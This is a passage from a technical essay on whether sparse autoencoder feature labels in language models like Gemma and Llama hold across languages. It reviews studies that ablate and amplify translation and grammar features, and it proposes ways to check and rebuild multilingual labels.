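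Tests on translated text measure only the feature's activation, $a_i$. The feature's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the same for every text, but the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ depends on the later layers and the surrounding words, so it can differ between languages. Suppose a "diseases" feature has an activation of 100 on a sentence in both English and Russian, but $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}$ is 0.001 in English and 0.0001 in Russian. Doubling the activation would raise the probability of the right word by about 10 percentage points in English and 1 point in Russian.

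According to the formula, amplification ($\alpha = 2$) and ablation ($\alpha = 0$) should have opposite effects, so a feature that helps with a task should improve the output when doubled and damage it when ablated. Doubling an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so any change from doubling shows that the feature was active. Anthropic's swaps between English, French and Chinese could not show this because they added features whether or not those features were already active.

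### A feature that starts a translation

In the most thorough test of this kind, *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B begin translating when a prompt asks for it. Using 98 English–Chinese sentence pairs, they found 1,004 features that fired at key positions in the prompt for more than 60% of the pairs. They then kept only the 45 that pushed the model's vector in a nearly constant direction.

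One measure of the effects was COMET, a neural network that predicts how a person would rate a translation by comparing it with the source text and a human reference. Its scores here run up to about 100. A language model also judged how many outputs were unfaithful, for example because they were in the wrong language, empty or off the subject.

Doubling feature 2291 in layer 12 raised COMET for English to Chinese from 73.6 to 78.0 and cut the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.2% to 10.4%. For Japanese, Russian and Arabic, it raised COMET by 1.2 to 2.8 points and cut the share of unfaithful outputs by about 13 points. The model also opened more of its answers with a phrase such as "Translation:", and for Arabic the share of such answers rose from 46% to 77%.

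Wu and colleagues conclude that the feature carries a language-independent instruction to start translating. But every instruction and source sentence was in English and only the output language varied, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the feature has the same function when the prompt is in another language.

### Twenty-two features found in every setting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, repeated the search with other prompt languages. They used the published code and thresholds on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with SAEs of about 16,000 features per layer, and searched in four settings that remove English step by step:

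| Translation | Language of the instruction | Features found, Gemma 2 | Features found, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | English | 42 | 45 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 | 104 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 | 65 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 | 206 |
| Found in all four | | 22 | 22 |

That both models ended with 22 is a coincidence, according to the researchers.

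The search suggested that 22 translation features work across languages. Nguyen and colleagues then doubled and ablated each one at the last token of the prompt, on 862 sentences that they had not used in the search. The table gives the change in COMET for six of the features, with doubling first and ablation second.

| Feature | English to Chinese, English prompt | Chinese to English, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, English prompt |
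|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, 5717 | +4.61 / −5.85 | +2.33 / −0.49 | +5.22 / −3.96 | +3.66 / −4.79 |
| Gemma 2, layer 2, 15089 | +0.06 / +0.08 | −0.29 / −0.20 | −0.92 / +0.44 | +0.31 / −0.18 |
| Gemma 2, layer 24, 8119 | +1.80 / −3.07 | −1.13 / +0.84 | +1.01 / −1.89 | +0.91 / −1.44 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, 14186 | +1.67 / −9.12 | −5.73 / +1.61 | −3.62 / −5.72 | −1.28 / −7.59 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, 2456 | +1.40 / −3.29 | +1.45 / −3.49 | +2.23 / −3.78 | +0.59 / −4.15 |
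| Gemma 3, layer 12, 273 | −3.14 / −19.72 | −1.39 / −10.49 | −2.05 / −17.94 | −6.41 / −18.67 |

In each model, one feature improved translation when doubled and damaged it when ablated in all four settings. These are feature 5717 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 and feature 2456 in layer 20 of Gemma 3. Their effects were much larger than those of the other features. Most of the others look like feature 15089, which produced small changes in no consistent direction.

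Neither of the two features that Wu and colleagues singled out is among the 42 that the repeat study found for English to Chinese. Wu and colleagues write in one place that their SAEs cover the MLP layers and in another that they cover the residual stream, so the same feature number may refer to different features in the two studies. The unmodified model's COMET score for English to Chinese also differs by ten points between the studies (73.6 and 63.3), so their gains aren't directly comparable.

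### Features that had no function to lose

The main result, 21 failures out of 22, is weak evidence that features stop working when the language changes, because most of these features had no useful effect even in English. Nguyen and colleagues also doubled the 20 Gemma 2 features that they had found only in the English-to-Chinese setting, and the best of them gained 0.65 points. Of all 42 features found in that setting, just three improved COMET there by more than one point. The other 39 fired reliably on translation prompts but had no useful effect on translation, even when the source text and instruction were in English.

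So recurrence is weak evidence of function, even within a single language. The filter for a constant direction does little to fix this. Ablating a feature changes the vector at that layer by $-a_i\mathbf{d}_i$, which lies along the same line whatever the text. If the researchers measured the change at that layer, every feature active on the token would pass. Measuring it at a later layer would make the filter more demanding, but the filter would still test the direction of the change, not whether it affects the translation.

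Of the three Gemma 2 features that helped with English to Chinese, only feature 5717 kept its function in every direction tested. Feature 8119 kept it for Chinese to Japanese, but its effects reversed for Chinese to English, where doubling hurt and ablation helped. Feature 14186 also reversed for Chinese to English, and for Chinese to Japanese both interventions hurt. Features 8119 and 14186 are in the last two layers, and a plausible guess is that they promote output in languages other than English, which helps only when the target is another language. Three features are too few to estimate a rate, but one in three is more relevant than 1 in 22 to whether function carries over, because it counts only features that helped with English to Chinese.

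A feature can also fail the test despite having large, consistent effects. Ablating feature 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered performance by 10 to 20 points in every setting, far more than ablating the winning feature did, and doubling it also lowered performance. The feature clearly matters in all four settings, perhaps for something more general than translation. It fails because the test was designed to find a feature that acts as a switch.

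In Gemma 3 the winning feature stands out less from the rest than in Gemma 2. Six of the other 21 features also changed COMET in the expected direction in all eight cells (doubling and ablation in four settings), though by smaller amounts. If the signs were independent coin flips, the expected number would be $21/256$, or about 0.08. The cells aren't independent, because they share sentences, but six is still a lot. These features may each contribute a little to the same function, in which case ablating any one of them could have little effect. Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature at a time and acknowledge that the 21 might contribute jointly.

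### One feature in 23 settings

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the two winning features on 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, including the four discovery settings. The languages were English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese.

In Gemma 2, doubling feature 5717 raised COMET in all 23 settings, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and ablating it lowered COMET in all 23, by 0.49 to 8.93 points. Both changes were largest for English to Russian. In Gemma 3, doubling feature 2456 raised COMET by up to 2.50 points, and the gain was statistically significant in 19 of the 23 settings (19 is the count in the paper's table, but its text gives 18 in one place). Ablating the feature lowered COMET by 1.26 to 4.95 points in 22 settings. The exception was Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction, where neither intervention had a significant effect.

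Doubling feature 5717 helped in all five settings that contain no English, by between 1.00 and 5.22 points. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained mostly on English text, so this is a good example of a feature whose function extends well beyond the main language of its training data.

Changing only the language of the instruction gives the cleanest comparison. These are the results for English to Chinese, again with doubling first:

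| Instruction in | Gemma 2, feature 5717 | Gemma 3, feature 2456 |
|---|---|---|
| English | +4.61 / −5.85 | +1.40 / −3.29 |
| Chinese | +3.70 / −5.09 | +2.27 / −3.29 |
| Vietnamese | +3.61 / −4.66 | +1.85 / −4.95 |
| Russian | +1.67 / −2.78 | +1.66 / −4.70 |
| Japanese | +1.57 / −2.60 | +2.50 / −4.58 |

In Gemma 2, the effect is less than half as large with a Japanese instruction as with an English one. In Gemma 3, the English instruction gives the smallest gain of the five. The effect has the same sign across languages, but its size varies, and the languages with the larger effects differ between the two models.

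Some of the variation comes from how often the model fails to translate without intervention, because the feature mainly affects whether the model translates at all. Without intervention, Gemma 2 failed to produce Chinese for 35.6% of the English sentences, often commenting on the text in English like a chat assistant. Doubling the feature cut that to 21.9%, and ablating it raised it to 52.9%. If the whole change in COMET came from sentences that switched between failing and being translated, each one gained or lost about 34 points, both for doubling ($4.61/0.137$) and for ablation ($5.85/0.173$). This is consistent with the feature changing whether the model translates but not how well.

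The feature can help little where the model rarely fails. Gemma 3 failed on only 5 to 11% of sentences in the discovery settings, and its gains are smaller. Effects are also smaller for translation into English. In Gemma 2, ablation lowered scores by an average of 1.1 points across the four such settings, compared with 4.3 in the other 19. This may be because COMET gives some credit to an English comment on a Chinese text for being in the right language. The paper's failure count can't test this, because it relies on a program that identifies the output's language and would accept such a comment as a translation. A smaller effect in one language therefore doesn't imply that the feature does less there.

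Two further checks gave weaker results than the main one. Nguyen and colleagues scored the outputs with chrF++, which counts the character sequences and words that a translation shares with the reference. Ablation lowered the score in almost every setting, but doubling feature 2456 in Gemma 3 also lowered it in 10 of the 23 settings, including two of the four discovery settings. The feature therefore doesn't show the expected pattern on this measure, although Nguyen and colleagues say it does. Four of the other 21 features show the pattern, with small effects.

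The other check tested whether feature 5717 affects tasks besides translation. Doubling it hardly changed Gemma 2's scores for summarising text or for finding names in it, but the model was already close to failing at both. Its summaries in Arabic scored 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its best summarisation score, for Vietnamese, was 0.131. With scores this low, the feature could matter for summarising without the test showing it.

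### Grammatical features shared by many languages

Results for grammar are more encouraging. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, including English, Hindi, Korean and Turkish. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which Cohere built for those 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English.

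They trained a simple classifier for each concept in each language, such as one that detects plurals in French, on sentences in which linguists had marked the grammar of each word. They then estimated each SAE feature's influence on each classifier, using the same kind of gradient approximation as the formula above, with the classifier's score as $m$. They kept the 32 most influential features per classifier and compared the lists between languages.

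The overlap reached 50%, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 features in common. Two lists drawn at random from a dictionary of this size would almost never share any. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Aya and Llama had similar overlaps, so sharing didn't require a balanced mixture of languages in training.

This evidence is better than a count of features that fire in both languages, because it excludes features that fire everywhere but influence nothing. Feature 15089 in the translation study would probably have been excluded. However, the influence is on a classifier, not on what the model writes.

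Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features and measured the classifiers again. Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the average accuracy for Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these reduced it to 64%, so a small number of very multilingual features account for most of the drop. Guessing would score 50% if the classes are balanced. The paper's project page, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), describes this as a collapse in the model's own ability to get agreement right. However, the experiment measured the classifiers, which read the vector at the layer where the features were removed. It shows that the information lies along shared directions at that layer, but not that later layers use it.

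The researchers tested the model's behaviour on translation. They picked one feature each for number, gender and tense, choosing those whose activating text was easiest to interpret. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation and checked whether the grammar of the output changed, for example from singular to plural. They left out the combination of Turkish and gender, because Turkish has no grammatical gender, and used 64 sentences for each of the others. Changing a single feature often changed the grammar of the output, but for some concepts it often didn't. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't state them in the text. The intervention rarely affected the other concepts.

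Like Anthropic's swaps, these successes show that the later layers can use the plural direction in several languages. The evidence that the features fire in those languages comes from the earlier steps, since a feature that never fires in a language can't influence that language's classifier. Together, these results make a strong case for a few features, but Brinkmann and colleagues also report limits. The best activation value varied by concept and language, the model sometimes produced nonsense, and some features that strongly influenced a classifier had no similar influence on the output.

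The four languages in the translation test, three of them Indo-European, are also closer to one another than the 23 in the classifier test. *TenseLoC* (2025), a study of tense in Llama-3.1-8B across eight languages including Hindi and Thai, reports that tense information transfers most strongly within a language family. It also reports that steering features for English tense improved the model's choice of tense in a fill-in-the-blank task by up to 11%.

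Brinkmann and colleagues measured how well their SAE for Llama works in nine languages, which is more direct evidence than Gemma Scope's loss on Europarl. Their score is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original vector, and 0 if it does as badly as with the vector set to zero. The score was 0.93 for English and French, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The SAE was trained on mostly English text, yet it lost little in French and noticeably more in Chinese. A feature's function may be easier to demonstrate in languages where the SAE's reconstruction is good.

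### Comparing the effect with the label

The two studies are compatible because they selected features differently. Nguyen and colleagues started with features that fire on the right prompts and found that few of them matter, while Brinkmann and colleagues started with features that matter to a classifier and found that many are shared across languages. Selecting by influence excludes features that fire but have little effect, which made up most of the features Nguyen and colleagues started with.

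Neither study tests an English label. Nguyen and colleagues did not use labels and named their feature after its effect on translations. Brinkmann and colleagues came closer by naming a feature "plural" and then checking that the output became plural in French or Turkish. But they based the name on text in several languages, and chose the feature because its pattern was clear. A Neuronpedia user starts with a label written mainly from English text, for a feature that nobody selected for its clarity.

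A direct test would sample features by their English labels, then ablate each one on English sentences that activate it and on translations of those sentences. For a feature labeled "diseases", the test could compare how much ablation lowers the probability of "malaria" after "The doctor diagnosed him with" and how much it lowers the probability of the Russian word in the translated sentence. The tokenizer may split the Russian word into more pieces, so the comparison should use the probability of the whole word. English paraphrases would again control for wording.

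Only features whose effect in English matches the label should count towards the result, since the others have no matching effect to test in other languages. If labelled features had the expected effect as rarely as the translation candidates did (3 in 42), a researcher would need to start with 1,400 features to finish with 100.

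## Labels and dictionaries built from several languages

Few users will ablate 1,400 features to learn whether a label is reliable in Russian. Checking when one feature fires takes much less work and doesn't change the label or the SAE. Other remedies rewrite the label or replace the SAE. Researchers have built versions of most of these, usually for another purpose, such as steering a model's output language. No published work seems to compare labels on translated text before and after any of these changes.

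### Checking an existing label

A user can shrink Karne's test to one feature and one extra language. For a feature labelled "diseases" and Russian, the steps are:

1. Collect 100 English sentences that fit the label and 100 that don't, without looking at the feature's activations. Include some close calls in the second group, such as sentences about hospital budgets.
2. Write an English paraphrase of each sentence, and translate the original into Russian. Karne filtered paraphrases with LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in any language, and required a similarity of at least 0.80. Ask a native speaker to read at least a sample as well.
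3. Run all 600 sentences through the model and the SAE. Record the feature's highest activation in each sentence and, if possible, its raw score before the threshold.
4. Calculate the miss rate on the fitting sentences and the false-fire rate on the others, separately for the originals, the paraphrases and the translations.
5. Subtract the paraphrase miss rate from the Russian one. Rewording alone can't explain the difference.
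6. Read the Russian sentences that activate the feature but don't fit the label. If they share a subject and their English originals leave the feature silent, its meaning may have shifted.

If the feature missed 30% of the Russian sentences and 10% of the paraphrases, the difference would be 20 points, plus or minus about 11. With only 40 fitting sentences, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so a smaller test can detect only large failures.

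The result fits on one line next to the label. For the invented "diseases" feature discussed earlier, the line would be "misses 22.5% of English paraphrases and 45% of translations; fires falsely on 10% and 5%". Karne complains that labels leave out this range.

The first step doesn't scale to a whole dictionary, because someone has to choose sentences for every label. A website could instead run the roughly 1,000 FLORES test sentences through an SAE in every language and publish the share of each feature's English firings that persist under paraphrase and translation. At 26 to 45 tokens per sentence, 20 languages would need less than a million tokens, compared with the 10 million that EleutherAI's pipeline uses for labelling. But a rare feature would fire on only a few of the 1,000 sentences, or on none.

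### Drawing the examples from several languages

The next remedy is to rewrite the label from examples in several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* labels its 540 language-specific features this way, using activations collected on text in 15 languages. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote each label from the feature's 40 top-activating examples. Writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them about $45. At those prices, a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $150 to label and $1,370 to score.

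They weren't trying to improve labels and wrote no English-only labels for comparison. Their results also suggest that a multilingual corpus isn't enough. The labels of the two English-specific features described earlier don't mention English, presumably because GPT-4.1 had no examples from other languages to compare.

A quota for each language would fix this. The labelling model could see ten activating snippets from each of four languages, along with translations that did not activate the feature. If a feature has fewer than ten activating snippets in one language, such as Russian, the label should include a note about the shortage.

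Quotas that require examples from several languages could make labels too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths. A labeller who sees English snippets about malaria and Russian ones about clinics might write "health", which covers both but is too broad to predict well where the feature activates in either language.

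The labelling model may also read some languages badly. In Karne's test, native speakers corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases written by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the ones that usually write labels. Writing Serbian is harder than reading it, so this figure is only a rough indication of how badly labelling models read it. Translating the snippets into English first would help the labelling model, but would hide whether a feature responds to spelling or script.

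### Several descriptions for one feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) avoids a single vague label by writing several narrower ones for each feature. The method draws 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spread evenly across that range. It converts the excerpts into vectors with a sentence encoder and sorts them into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly.

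To score a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then computed an AUC comparing the feature's average activation on those texts with its activation on 1,000 control texts. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes only one. Picking the best of five inflates the score, so this comparison favors the newer method. When the researchers gave features descriptions that belonged to other features, the best of five still scored 0.65. The 0.85 is a real gain over that chance baseline.

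The method did no better than a competing method on 60 Gemma Scope SAE features. The best of its five descriptions scored 0.54, and the other method's single description scored 0.58, with widely overlapping intervals. The paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, so a feature that is at zero on both texts would lower the score, and guessing may not score 0.5. Whatever guessing would score, the experiment doesn't show that using several descriptions improves SAE labels, even in English.

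Kopf and colleagues did not include language as one of the dimensions, and they used the English part of C4, a public collection of web text, for all their main experiments. They acknowledge that taking examples from the strongest activations makes the descriptions depend on the corpus.

The method could be extended to other languages, but two of its steps would need care:

- **Sampling:** If a feature responds more weakly to Russian, few Russian excerpts will reach the top 1%. Kopf and colleagues found that sampling from the top quarter gave the same score for GPT-2 XL neurons (0.85), so a wider range may be affordable.
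- **Clustering:** An encoder that groups texts by topic would put English and Russian texts about disease in the same cluster and hide any difference between them. Clustering each language separately would avoid this, and a reader could then compare the descriptions for signs of a meaning shift.

The main obstacle is time. Producing the five descriptions takes about nine minutes per feature on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take just over 100 days, even without adding languages. Kopf and colleagues also tried smaller labelling models and got poor or generic descriptions, even on English text.

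### Averaging activations over translations

A feature that fires on both a sentence and its translation is more likely to respond to the content than a feature that fires on only one of them. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) uses this idea to match concepts between ontologies, which are formal lists of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. The ontologies describe academic conferences, and experts had already marked 174 pairs of entries that mean the same thing, such as "Author" in two ontologies.

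They turned each entry into a short and a long English text, then machine-translated both into French and Chinese. The short text for "Author" reads "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter and hasRelatedPaper Paper". They ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B with 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers. For each entry, they kept only the features active in both English and the other language, and averaged the two activations. For example, activations of 57.1 in English and 21.1 in Chinese average to 39.1.

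Finally, they measured how similar the resulting lists were for each pair of entries and correlated that similarity with whether the experts had matched the pair. A higher correlation means the features are better at identifying entries with the same meaning.

| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

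Three of the four averages are clearly better than English alone, but the fourth, French with the long text, is not. The researchers compared the 174 matched pairs with an equal number of unmatched ones, so each layer's correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and a gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

The improvement may have little to do with language. Keeping only the features that two texts share removes accidental firings, and two English texts could do this just as well. O'Reilly and colleagues had a short and a long English description of every entry, so they could have averaged over those two as a paraphrase control.

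Their own example also shows that the method doesn't fix labels. For the long "Author" text, 11 different features fired in English and 8 in Chinese, with 3 in common. According to Neuronpedia, one of the three responds to the token "Sant", one to numerical outputs and one to the token "N", none of which relates to authors. The researchers concede that the labels don't match the concept, but suggest that the shared features are closer to pure meaning. A simpler explanation is that these features respond to the format of the texts. The only feature page the paper links to is for layer 0, which is probably too early in the model for much meaning.

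Averaging could still help choose which features should get a language-neutral label. It would have to be combined with the label check, because it discards features that fire in only one language, whose labels most need a warning.

### Dictionaries trained on evenly mixed languages

All of these remedies keep the existing SAE, so they can't add a feature that it lacks. Training a new SAE can, but every label then has to be made again. The training can take only about three hours on one GPU for each SAE, as it did for Al Ghussin and colleagues in *Multilingual Steering by Design*.

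Each of the two sets contains 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, one split equally among 21 languages and the other only in English. But a run of 30,000 steps with 4,096 tokens each uses only about 123 million tokens, or about 6 million per language in the multilingual set. Each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on far more, billions of tokens.

They tested this by steering the model. They subtracted the average activations for all other languages from the average for the target language, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. For example, the prompt might ask in Chinese for a translation of an English sentence while the steering pushed the model towards Russian. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, then the COMET score, at the layers their selection rule favours.

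| Model and layer | SAE trained on 21 languages | SAE trained on English | Public SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4% / 73.6 | 52.2% / 73.2 | 45.0% / 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3% / 58.2 | 21.7% / 55.3 | 25.3% / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | 58.2% / 66.3 | 62.1% / 60.4 | 0.5% / 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 57.0% / 73.3 | 60.9% / 71.6 | 0.1% / 2.7 |

At layer 14 of Gemma, the multilingual SAE beats the public one by 11.8 COMET points, and the English-only SAE beats the public one by 11.4. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from something the two new SAEs share, such as the Wikipedia text, the training recipe or a better fit with the steering strength, which was fixed for each model. The remaining 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

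The mixture of languages seems to matter more in some other rows. It adds 5.8 points at layer 13 of Llama, although the English-only SAE produced the intended language slightly more often. The paper describes the gains as smaller on Llama than on Gemma, but the average COMET gap between the two new sets at these layers is larger on Llama.

Better steering doesn't imply better labels, because the steering vector combines many features and can work even if none of them has a label that holds in Russian. The paper doesn't test labels, but Al Ghussin and colleagues have released both sets of SAEs, so someone could label the two dictionaries in the same way and compare their miss rates on translations. The only results for Cohere Labs' Tiny Aya SAEs, which were also trained on evenly mixed text, are counts of shared features.

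### Transcoders trained on five languages

Harrasse and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what a model's MLPs compute. They sampled about 200 million training tokens evenly from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese because they expected an uneven sample to bias the features towards the dominant language.

They varied the share of English in the language model's own training text but did not train a transcoder on an uneven mix of languages for comparison, so the middle-layer sharing they found can't be credited to the balanced dictionary. Reconstruction is reasonable (over 70% of the variance explained), but they don't report it by language.

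The paper also reports that 77 to 84% of the features specific to another language overlap with features specific to English, and that this share rises with the amount of English the model saw in training. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The published figures must come from a different calculation.

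A failure in Arabic is more informative about labels. The researchers asked their models for the opposite of "men" in each language, and grouped features by hand using automatic labels and top-activating examples. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features about men and women, and the model answered wrongly. It answered correctly when the researchers amplified that group and suppressed a competing one. The group appeared in the Arabic graph when only half of the training text was English.

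The transcoder was trained on as much Arabic as English, so balanced training data doesn't guarantee that a feature labelled "men and women" will matter in Arabic. The language model has to use the feature there too. The models were small, with up to 178 million parameters. The researchers also pruned the graphs, so the features may have been weakly active rather than inactive.

### What balanced training could make worse

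An even mixture of languages also differs from the language model's training text. Al Ghussin and colleagues give each of their 21 languages, including Tibetan and Maltese, the same share as English, whereas Gemma 2's developers describe its training text as primarily English. The SAE therefore uses part of its dictionary for languages that the model may barely represent, and topics that are rare in English could lose their features. A topic that comes up once in a million English tokens would appear about 123 times in the training data of an English-only SAE, but only about 6 times in the English part of the multilingual SAE's data. Text in the other languages would make up for this only if it also covered the topic and the model represented the topic in a similar way.

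Balanced training could increase the miss rate of an English label, because absorption becomes more likely in a language that is common in the SAE's training data. The dictionary as a whole would represent Russian better, but a search for the label "diseases" would find fewer Russian sentences. A researcher could recognise the features that fired instead only if their labels were also based on Russian examples.
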